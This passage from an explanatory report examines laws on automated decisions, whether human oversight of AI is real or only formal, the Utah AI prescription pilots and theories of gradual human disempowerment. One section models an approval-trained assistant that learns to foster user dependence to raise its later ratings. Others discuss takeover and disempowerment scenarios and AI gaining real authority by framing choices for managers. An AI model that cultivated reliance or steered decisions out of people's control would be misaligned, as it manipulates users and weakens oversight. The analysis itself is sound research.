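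Most of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028. The lawmakers' stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

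Article 86 isn't among the postponed rules, so the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026. For now, though, it may have almost no effect, because it depends on a system being high-risk and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A court could get round this by reading Article 86 as referring directly to the list in Annex III. The exemption for existing systems is harder to avoid. If a high-risk system is on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers the organisations that supply and use it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model. Read literally, this means that an employer who buys scheduling software in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design may never owe a driver an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2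 August 2030, so the benefits claimant should eventually be better protected than the driver.

The Omnibus also weakened the Act's one general provision on skill. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to support the development of that understanding but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. Neither version required them to teach the people an AI system scores or schedules.

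### A treaty that has not taken effect

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's principles include human dignity, individual autonomy, transparency and accountability.

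The convention's provisions on remedies go further than Article 22 of the GDPR. They cover decisions that an AI system has substantially informed, as well as fully automated ones. They also say that affected people should get enough information to contest the decision and, where appropriate, the use of the system itself. Provision for contesting a system's use is unusual, and it would suit a driver who thinks nobody should score drivers this way. The convention also asks states to encourage digital skills and to put important questions about AI to public discussion, but lets them decide when and how.

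No one can rely on any of this yet, because the treaty isn't in force. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified the treaty. It takes effect at least three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The EU isn't a member, so all three of those ratifications are still missing.

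Even then, states could either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies, as Norway has declared it will, or address the risks from those companies through other measures. The EU has declared that it will use the AI Act for this purpose. So the treaty might add little protection for a driver in the EU whose employer's software is exempt from the Act.

### Digital integrity and the right to compute

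Voters in two Swiss cantons have approved a new right to "digital integrity". In Geneva, 94 per cent voted in June 2023 to add it to the canton's constitution. The right includes online security, a right to be forgotten, a right to an offline life and protection against abusive processing of data about a person's digital life. The canton must also promote digital inclusion and public awareness. Neuchâtel's voters approved their own version in November 2024 by a similarly large majority.

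The right to an offline life is a right to refuse, and most of the laws above protect refusal weakly. A benefits claimant in Geneva could reasonably use it to insist on a paper form or a clerk at a counter, but a program could still decide her claim after the clerk typed it in. Since federal law governs most data processing by private companies in Switzerland, a cantonal right mainly binds the canton's own authorities.

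The Montana Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, protects a quite different kind of empowerment, people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Any state restriction on this ability must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act also requires organisations that let AI control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy.

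This is a liberty with a strong immunity against the state, and it could help people with little power. A driver could run an AI model on his own computer to check his employer's scores, and Montana would struggle to forbid it. But the Act doesn't oblige the employer to give him the data, and it protects the employer's computers as well as his. If Montana required every automated heating system to have a manual switch, a building's owner might challenge the rule as a restriction on lawful computing. One person's right to use machines can therefore conflict with other people's right to control the machines that govern them.

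### Changing the system

Data protection law gives each driver claims about his own data and the decisions made about him, but it doesn't require anyone to ask drivers what the rule behind those decisions should be. Suppose two hundred drivers each use the GDPR to contest a bad score, and some find errors and get a better one. Even if every challenge succeeded, the company could apply the same rule to all two hundred again the next week.

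Groups can still make good use of individual rights. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to explain automated decisions about drivers, in cases that a drivers' union had supported. Sometimes a court stops a whole system, as the District Court of The Hague did in 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a program that the Dutch government used to look for welfare fraud. Civil society groups and a trade union federation had sued, and the court found the law behind the program too opaque to be compatible with the right to private life. The groups won more than any single claimant could have by contesting a decision, but they gained no right to help design what came next.

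Labour law gives people more control. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that monitors their behaviour or performance. The council also has a say over when the working day begins and ends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board makes a binding decision. Employees had this power over workplace rules decades before people worried about AI agents. Since 2021, the council hasn't had to show that it needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI. But these protections depend on who counts as an employee of the company. Cleaners who work for a contractor would normally vote for the contractor's council, which has no say over the heating in the office they clean.

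The EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who work through apps. Platforms must tell these workers about automated monitoring and decision systems, and workers can have a human review important decisions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially, but can go ahead even if the representatives object. Under the AI Act, other employers will only have to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, starting in December 2027.

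The newer laws on data and AI give more protection to individuals facing single decisions than to groups that want to change a system. Workers in countries with strong labour law are a partial exception. People who depend on a benefits program have no equivalent of a works council, although they are often less able than workers to leave.

The table sets each law against the six entitlements. "No" means only that the provisions described above don't grant the entitlement.

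| Law | Understanding | Refusal | Contestation | Rule-making | Skill | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN covenant, Articles 1 and 25 | No | No | No | Citizens, in public affairs | No | Voters can replace representatives |
| GDPR | How the system used her data | Solely automated decisions, with exceptions | Yes, if based on contract or consent | No | No | Can withdraw consent, where the system relies on it |
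| UK Act of 2025 | Information about the decision | Mainly where sensitive data is involved | Yes, for significant automated decisions | No | No | Can withdraw consent, where the system relies on it |
| EU AI Act (most high-risk duties from December 2027) | AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Only by the overseer | Only through the overseer | Workers receive information only | Support for staff who work with AI | Overseer can stop the system |
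| Council of Europe convention (not in force) | Enough to contest the decision | No | Yes, sometimes including the system's use | Public discussion, at the state's discretion | States encourage it | No |
| Digital integrity, Geneva | Public awareness | Offline life | No | No | Digital inclusion | No |
| Montana Right to Compute Act | No | No | Only restrictions by the state | No | No | No |
| EU platform work directive | Yes | No automated account closures | Human review | Consultation | No | No |
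| German works councils | Information for the council | Council can withhold agreement | Conciliation board | Joint decision with the employer | Expert help | Council can reopen an agreement |

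## When is human control over a machine real, and when is it only formal?

An overseer who can reverse a driver's score might open his record, see that the software counted a hospital visit as an absence, and correct it. Or she might approve four hundred scores in a morning without opening any records. The driver has the same formal protection in both cases.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people feared killings for which nobody would be responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

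A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. If an illness makes 18 degrees dangerous for a worker, that is a reason to heat the office. Heating software tracks that reason if it warms the room once she explains her illness, but not if it responds only to the energy bill.

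Tracing requires that the system's behaviour and effects lead back to at least one designer or user who understands both the technology and their own moral responsibility for what it does. An engineer who knows every line of a scoring program but doesn't know that a benefits office uses it doesn't meet this condition. Neither does an official who knows she is responsible for refusals but can't tell what the scores mean.

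Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A fire door that closes automatically can be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the reason people want it closed and an engineer can answer for how it works. But a clerk who stamps every refusal a program produces may add no control.

The conditions do not specify whose reasons are relevant, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge. If only the employer's reasons count, an energy monitor could be under meaningful human control while the workers have no say in it. Meaningful human control is therefore a weaker standard than empowerment, because it ensures only that somebody is in control and can answer for the results, even if that person is the one the workers are complaining about.

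### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of engineers, philosophers and designers in Delft, wanted conditions for real human control that developers could use. They propose four properties and illustrate them with automated cars and software that scores job applicants from video interviews.

The system should have an explicit operating domain with both technical and moral limits. Developers of automated cars already specify the roads and weather their cars can handle. Developers of the interview software would also have to decide what the software ought to do, which might include reducing discrimination and leaving applicants some control over how they present themselves. These aims can conflict, so the developers would have to consult both employers and applicants.

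People and software also need compatible models of the situation and of each other's abilities. It is dangerous if a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. In hiring, the employer, the applicant and the software may each use a different definition of "creativity".

People responsible for a machine need both the authority and the ability to control it. A driver who is allowed to take the wheel at any time has the authority, but if the car warns her only at the last second, she doesn't have the ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier research on human-machine systems that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority.

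What the software does should be explicitly linked to what people decided. An employer who sets the passing score for interviews should know at the time that he is responsible for its effects. If an applicant later asks why she was rejected, a log should link the rejection to his decision.

### How control becomes nominal

A common reason human control is only formal is *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it themselves. They may act on bad advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Experience doesn't reliably prevent this, and people have good reason to relax when a machine is usually right.

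Reviewers may also have too little time or information. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. A program had picked out the requests, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the account.

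Approval can also become a habit when objecting takes more effort than agreeing. An official can accept a program's refusal with one click, but to overrule it she may have to write a justification, miss her daily target and take the blame if she is wrong. Her employer can make her authority too difficult to use without formally reducing it.

People are sometimes held responsible for a machine they no longer control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and its makers. In March 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds before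 the crash, but the software failed to predict her path, and the operator was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but people are bad at watching for hours while a machine drives competently, and a company can foresee that lapse and plan for it.

### What reviewers do when the machine is wrong

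Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly couldn't do what the policies required. Worse, the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt faulty software. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight worked before they relied on it.

Two years later Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the people alone when they were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one of the experiments, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73 per cent of the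 time and people 55 per cent. Together they managed 69 per cent.

Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used much weaker AI. Later ones provide more evidence about why reviewers fail. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with optional advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Although all the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, those offered the flawed advice scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for those offered sound advice.

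Human reviewers can also adopt a machine's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, people followed them up to 90 per cent of the time. An employer relying on these reviewers to catch discrimination would have caught very little of it.

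In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues tested what happens when disagreeing with an AI system takes more work. They had 2,784 people check the system's suggestions for labelling images. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably.

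People can trust a machine too little as well as too much. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky (2025) ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) found strong over-reliance when they offered people an AI assistant for short reasoning puzzles. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced that loss but didn't eliminate it.

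These results are compatible if the basic difficulty is knowing when to defer. Most participants did artificial tasks in which nobody could be harmed, so real reviewers may try harder. But the experimenters planted far more errors than a good system would make, and rare errors are generally harder to catch.

A reviewer also has to be better at telling wrong decisions from right ones when errors are rare. Suppose a program decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 20 of those mistakes but also overturns 4 per cent of the 950 correct decisions introduces 38 new mistakes, so the total rises from 50 to 68. To reduce the total, she must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. If the program got 200 claims wrong, she would only need to be more than four times as likely. So as a program improves, a reviewer whose judgement stays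 the same can go from reducing the number of mistakes to increasing it.

### Approving and interrupting an AI agent

An AI agent may take hundreds of actions in a row, so its user has to decide which ones to check. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, analysed records of how people use the company's programming agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before many actions, but users can let it proceed without asking. Newer users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent.

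But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped the agent in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work it does between two messages from the user), compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. The researchers think users move from checking each step to watching the whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, because someone who approves every action has less need to interrupt. The change could even improve control, if experienced users spend their attention on the steps that matter. But the figures don't show how many harmful actions they missed, and they may have differed from newer users from the start.

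Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that users approve 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. The rate could be high because the agent rarely asks for anything it shouldn't, or because users approve requests without checking them. To tell which, someone has to know what the users should have refused. An employer could occasionally insert a request that a reviewer ought to refuse and count how many are approved, much as airports test their staff with images of fake weapons. Anthropic instead introduced a mode in which a second AI model screens the actions. The second model missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. A person may well miss more, but a user who turns on the screening has delegated part of the oversight as well as the work.

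### Is there a right to a human decision?

If human review often fails, it is less clear why anyone should have a right to it. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for such a right is weak. Human decision-makers can be biased and inconsistent, and their stated reasons aren't always their real ones. Huq thinks a right to a *well-calibrated machine decision* would serve people better, provided the system's design takes account of accuracy, fair procedure, privacy and equality. On this view, if the machine is more accurate, insisting on a human decision subjects some people to avoidable errors.

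John Tasioulas, who bases human rights on shared human interests, replies that how someone reaches a decision can matter as well as the result. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), he contrasts medical diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient with a suspected cancer may care almost entirely about getting a correct diagnosis. A defendant has reason to want a judge who can take responsibility for the sentence and who is a fellow citizen, subject to the same law. A more accurate machine could offer neither. For Tasioulas, its accuracy counts in its favour and may sometimes be decisive, but isn't always enough.

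Huq and Tasioulas both have a point about the woman whose disability claim a program refused. Whether she meets the medical criteria is partly a factual question, and she has a strong interest in a correct answer. But officials also have to judge what counts as being able to work, and she might reasonably want to put her case to someone who could imagine being in her position. Huq could reply that an exhausted official with a target to meet won't do that. This is a serious practical problem for Tasioulas's position, because a human who only signs the machine's decision adds neither accuracy nor the relationship he values. A right to a human decision is therefore worth having only if the human has the time, information and authority to overrule the machine.

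It also matters who starts the review. Suppose the same reviewer sees only those of the 1,000 claims where the claimant asks for a human. If 100 people ask, and the program was wrong about 40 of them, she corrects 16 mistakes and introduces two or three, so the total number of mistakes falls from 50 to about 36. The claimants' requests pick out cases where the program is more likely to be wrong, because claimants know things about their lives that the program lacks. A right to a human on request could therefore satisfy much of what both Huq and Tasioulas want, but it doesn't help people who don't know they can ask.

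### An acne prescription in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial that shows how human control can be reduced in stages. The company Nolla Health lets adults with mild or moderate acne upload photographs of their faces and answer health questions. An AI system then prescribes a cream or other skin treatment from a list approved in advance. Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. Accounts of those stages differ, so the middle column below follows ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the last follows the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

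| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | The state's own description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves every prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription in advance |
| 2 | The AI prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily | Physicians review its decisions weekly |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample every week | Monthly audits of at least 10 per cent, plus every reported harm or disagreement |

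In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the pharmacy. Her control is meaningful if she looks at the photographs and forms her own view. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its system's recommendations in real cases, so she will rarely have reason to object and could get into the habit of approving everything.

That would also distort the state's test for loosening review, which requires physicians and the AI to agree at least 95 per cent of the time. A physician who had stopped checking would agree every time, and her agreement would count as evidence that the system needed less review. Having two physicians helps only if they don't both rely on the AI's answer. A better test would have them write down their own choice before seeing the recommendation, at least in some cases. Habitual agreement is less likely to satisfy the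 state's other requirement, that the system never miss a "hard stop", such as a patient who is pregnant or under 18. Even so, a hundred patients without a missed stop would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3 per cent.

In the second stage, the physician can no longer prevent a prescription but can still cancel it. For acne cream this is probably enough, because using the wrong one for a day or even a week will rarely do lasting harm. Review after the fact works when it happens before the harm develops. It would be a poor safeguard for a drug that could cause a dangerous reaction with the first dose, and Utah has kept pills out of the trial.

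In the third stage, physicians no longer control most individual prescriptions. If the AI wrote 1,000 a month and five were wrong, a perfect audit of a random 10 per cent would have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Over three months at the same error rate, the chance would be about 79 per cent. The audits could therefore be a reasonable way to detect a fault in the system, but for each patient with a wrong prescription, there would be a 90 per cent chance that no physician checked it in the audit.

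The people who run the system can keep meaningful control in this stage if they act on what the audits find. A severe harm returns the system to full physician review and must be reported to the state within 24 hours. The state can also end the trial at any time. The tracing condition would still be met, because the results would lead back to people who understand the system and can change it.

The physician is in a more awkward position, because every prescription goes out under her licence, including those no physician has seen. If she can change the AI's instructions or pause it, her responsibility roughly matches her authority. Otherwise she could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors she had little power to prevent. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reduces this risk by making the company fully responsible for running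 the system and forbidding it to disclaim liability for harm to patients, but the physician is still subject to the ordinary licensing standards.

Patients can ask to speak to a human physician for free at any hour, and this doesn't change as review loosens. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, they also check in every week, and the company passes them to a clinician if the treatment isn't working. So a patient whose skin is burning can get help at any stage. But she is worse off in the third stage if she has a problem she can't recognise, such as a rash that isn't acne, because she depends on someone else to notice it.

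An earlier trial suggests that oversight may loosen more slowly than planned. Since January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions in Utah, with physicians reviewing the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data showing 2,317 requests by September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, though reviewers who agree may be making the same mistake.

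The Doctronic trial also had a control problem that no reviewer could have fixed. The head of the state's medical licensing board said he and his colleagues learned of the trial from the news (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of objection. The board now has a working group that comments on new proposals, including Nolla's. Patients have no such group, though they can read the agreement and email the state about it. The company and two state offices decide how often a physician must agree with the AI before she stops checking its prescriptions in advance.

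## Why might control pass from people to machines as machines become more capable?

Utah's public agreement sets out how physicians will give up control over acne prescriptions, but in most areas of life nobody writes such an agreement. People may hand decisions to machines because deciding without help has become too expensive, or because they have got used to taking advice. They may also lose control when institutions stop needing them, or when the owners of capable machines use them to control other people.

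### The price of deciding for oneself

Suppose a woman has to make a yes-or-no decision and gets $100 only if she is right. She is right 80 per cent of the time and values the effort of thinking it through at $5, so deciding for herself is worth $75 on average. A machine that is right 85 per cent of the time would get her an average of $85 without the effort, so keeping the decision costs her $10. If the machine improves to 97 per cent, keeping the decision costs her $22, even though she decides as well as before and nobody has forbidden her to decide.

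She could try to keep control by thinking the matter through and overruling the machine whenever she disagrees. But if their mistakes are independent, she will be right in only 41 per cent of her disagreements with the weaker machine and 11 per cent of those with the better one. Unless she has information the machine lacks, she would make fewer mistakes by always accepting its answer.

People seem willing to pay something for control. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants had all the information they needed to earn the most money, but still gave up some earnings to control their own payoffs. Overconfidence didn't explain this. In two laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting in *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants kept too many decisions even when they knew the available agent would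 do better, but they were more willing to delegate to an AI agent than to a human one. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people's views on how much to leave to AI agents depended partly on trust and money, and partly on how much they valued taking part in the activity.

Wanting to keep control does little to protect it if the amount people would pay for it stays the same while the price rises. If the woman would pay up to $15 to decide for herself, she keeps the decision when the machine is right 85 per cent of the time but gives it up when the machine is right 97 per cent of the time.

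Other people can also make it harder to keep deciding for oneself. *Why we might freely relinquish our autonomy to AI* discusses research on dividing scarce resources, such as office space, when AI advice is available. In experiments, people failed to take turns and came into conflict over whether to follow the advice. Someone who insists on deciding for herself may therefore annoy her colleagues as well as get a worse result.

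### How use becomes reliance

A person who delegates one decision to save effort may delegate the next without thinking about whether to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later, she follows them turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the advice.

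Oberman's model represents her reliance as a number, $e$, which is the share of her behaviour that follows the machine's advice. The rest of the time, she does what she would have done anyway. After each round of advice, her reliance becomes

$$e_{\text{next}}=(1-d)\,e+h\,(1-e)$$

Here $h$ is how strongly the machine's messages build reliance, and $d$ is the rate at which reliance fades. Reliance can grow only into $1-e$, the share of her behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice, so growth slows as her reliance increases.

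Suppose $h$ is 0.05 and $d$ is 0.01. Her reliance starts at 0 and reaches 0.05 after one round, 0.097 after two and about 0.59 after 20. It keeps rising towards $h/(h+d)$, or about 0.83, where growth and fading cancel out. If the machine stopped building reliance after round 20, her reliance would fall much more slowly than it rose, taking about 69 more rounds to halve.

Relying on a machine does a person no harm while its advice is good. Oberman therefore measures her power by what she could still achieve no matter what the machine advised, and he presents this measure as a mathematical version of Pettit's non-domination. In his simplest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task she values and an easy alternative. If her reliance is 0.59 and the machine always recommends the easy alternative, she does the task she values in only 41 per cent of rounds. So her protection against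 bad advice shrinks as her reliance grows, even if the machine never gives bad advice.

A machine could build this reliance without anyone intending it. Developers often train AI systems to produce answers that users approve of. Oberman assumes that people who already rely on a machine question it less and so rate the same answer more highly. In his example, a message that encourages dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer and immediately loses 0.1 points of approval. But the reliance created by the first such message adds 0.01 points in every later round. These gains would make up for the loss in ten later rounds if all rounds counted equally, but take fifteen because each round counts 5 per cent less than the one before.

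The machine gets the most approval by simply answering when a session lasts up to 15 rounds, but in a 16-round session it gets more by first encouraging some dependence, even though the way it is rewarded hasn't changed. An assistant that remembers its user for years has far longer to make up for the approval it loses at first.

In the model, people either follow advice or act as if they hadn't received it, but a driver who sees an unexpected turn on the screen might infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman also leaves out the loss of skill through disuse and any change in what the person wants, which probably makes the model too optimistic. On the other hand, it may be too pessimistic in assuming that reliance fades slowly, since one embarrassing mistake can make people stop trusting a machine at once. The values of $h$ and $d$ above are illustrative, and estimating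 the actual values would require evidence from real users.

### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control of society as a whole, even if no machine sought power and AI never improved suddenly. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers, so they have to pay them. Governments need taxpayers, so they have some reason to listen to them. Cultures also depend on people, because a way of life that left its followers unable to work or raise children would tend to die out.

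Next, machines become cheaper or better than people in almost every role, including making decisions, producing art and keeping people company. A company that keeps its human staff then loses business to one that doesn't. Sharma and colleagues expect people to lose out first to other people working with AI, and only later to AI working alone.

The change may be sudden in some industries. In the economic model of *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), companies that employ both people and machines gradually reduce their share of human workers as AI improves. But if some companies use only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in AI can wipe out all the human-only companies.

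Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. Kulveit and his colleagues give the example of a state that raises most of its money by taxing AI profits instead of its citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this to countries that depend on oil revenue, including Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably, though both countries show that a government can provide for people while giving them little say in how it rules. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that people do better if they secure a say in government before the state stops depending on their taxes. The paper recommends taxing AI early for a similar reason.

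Finally, losing control in one area makes it harder to keep control in another. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. The officials who would have to set limits may also rely on AI for advice. Kulveit and his colleagues think this process could become worldwide and permanent. They think it could even end in human extinction, because people need a large share of the world's resources to live well, and institutions that didn't need people might use those resources for something else.

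### Would everyone lose control?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that people will gradually lose control to machines. If wages disappeared, the owners of capital would still have an income, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned. The few dozen people who lead the most powerful states and AI companies could also ask their AI systems, if these were truthful, what was about to happen, and coordinate to prevent it. Davidson expects power to become concentrated among a few people instead. He guesses that if developers can make AI do what they intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

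Kulveit has replied that owning something is useful only while the state enforces property rights, so people who live off investments depend heavily on a state that may no longer need them. He also doubts that formal power will continue to bring real power. The King decides very little of what the British government does in his name. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power visibly, through civil war and revolution.

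People can also lose control while keeping the formal right to decide. Economists distinguish this right from real authority, which tends to go to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs between them can gain real authority while managers still approve the result. For example, a minister who chooses between three policies that a program has drafted may never learn of a fourth.

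Davidson's objection still seems right about the people at the very top, who would have the strongest reasons and the best means to keep control. That is little reassurance to everyone else, because a driver who loses all influence is about as powerless whether a few dozen people end up in control or nobody does.

Another criticism is that the argument treats people as too passive, because it assumes that each change makes the next more likely and that these changes meet almost no resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, rioters destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. The EU protects workers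 more than the United States does, and China's government controls companies' use of AI more tightly. He therefore thinks a single worldwide loss of control is less likely than a mixture of outcomes, some of them violent.

People would probably resist, but a strike works only while employers need the strikers. The screenwriters could halt production because the studios couldn't yet replace them. Workers can break machines even when no one needs their labor, but the riots Jedlička describes had mostly short-lived effects. People have the most bargaining power early on, when the harm is hardest to see, which weakens Davidson's suggestion that a slow process leaves plenty of time to respond.

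A vote, unlike a strike, counts equally whether or not the economy needs the voter. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses legal liability for AI agents, makes this point against Kulveit and his colleagues. It argues that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains to those who lose their jobs. This is a good answer as long as elected governments can still carry out their decisions.

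*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but it counts them as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on machines isn't enough to meet this test. A country whose electricity grid runs on software depends on that software, but remains in control if officials can change the software's objectives and engineers can run the grid without it.

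### Machines that serve their owners

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, feared that machines could concentrate power. *Self-governing systems* quotes his warning in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* that a person or group might use governing machines to "increase their control over the rest of the human race". On this view, the danger comes from the people who own the machines and exists even if the machines do exactly what those people want.

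Machines extend their owners' control mainly by replacing the people who would otherwise have to help. Suppose a company has 2,000 drivers and 100 supervisors. Any supervisor can overlook a late start when a driver's child is ill, explain to the drivers how their scores work, or refuse to carry out an unfair order. If software supervises the drivers instead, the owner needs only a few engineers, and most of these checks on the owner disappear. Government power is limited in the same way, because officials and soldiers can disobey.

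Software can also hide its owner. A driver who blames "the app" for his shifts may not think to complain to the company. But if he finds out who set the scheduling rule, he has someone to make a claim against. That puts him in a better position than people in the scenario Kulveit and his colleagues describe, where every company and government might be responding to competitors and none could stop the process alone.

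### How capable machines could give people more control

Wiener also saw that the same technology could free people to pursue their own interests. An AI assistant can explain a driver's contract, look for patterns in a year of his scores and draft his complaint. Without it, he might need a lawyer and a statistician, and he probably couldn't afford either. If a program refused a woman's disability claim, she could use an assistant to find out how to appeal and what evidence to send.

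Help like this can weaken hierarchies that depend on some people knowing more than others. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI disrupts these hierarchies by giving every worker access to expert knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) reaches mostly pessimistic conclusions, but it cites a study in which AI helped customer service agents by giving them relevant background on each problem.

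Delegation can increase a person's control. Suppose the woman with the $100 decision has four possible goals. Alone, she would attain whichever one she chose 80 per cent of the time, and with the machine, 97 per cent of the time. Delegating would raise her goal-attainment power from 1.36 to 1.91 bits, with $\zeta = 2$ and no penalty for delay. She can also choose which decisions to delegate. Keeping ten decisions like the first would cost her $220, but she could delegate nine and pay $22 to keep the one she cares about.

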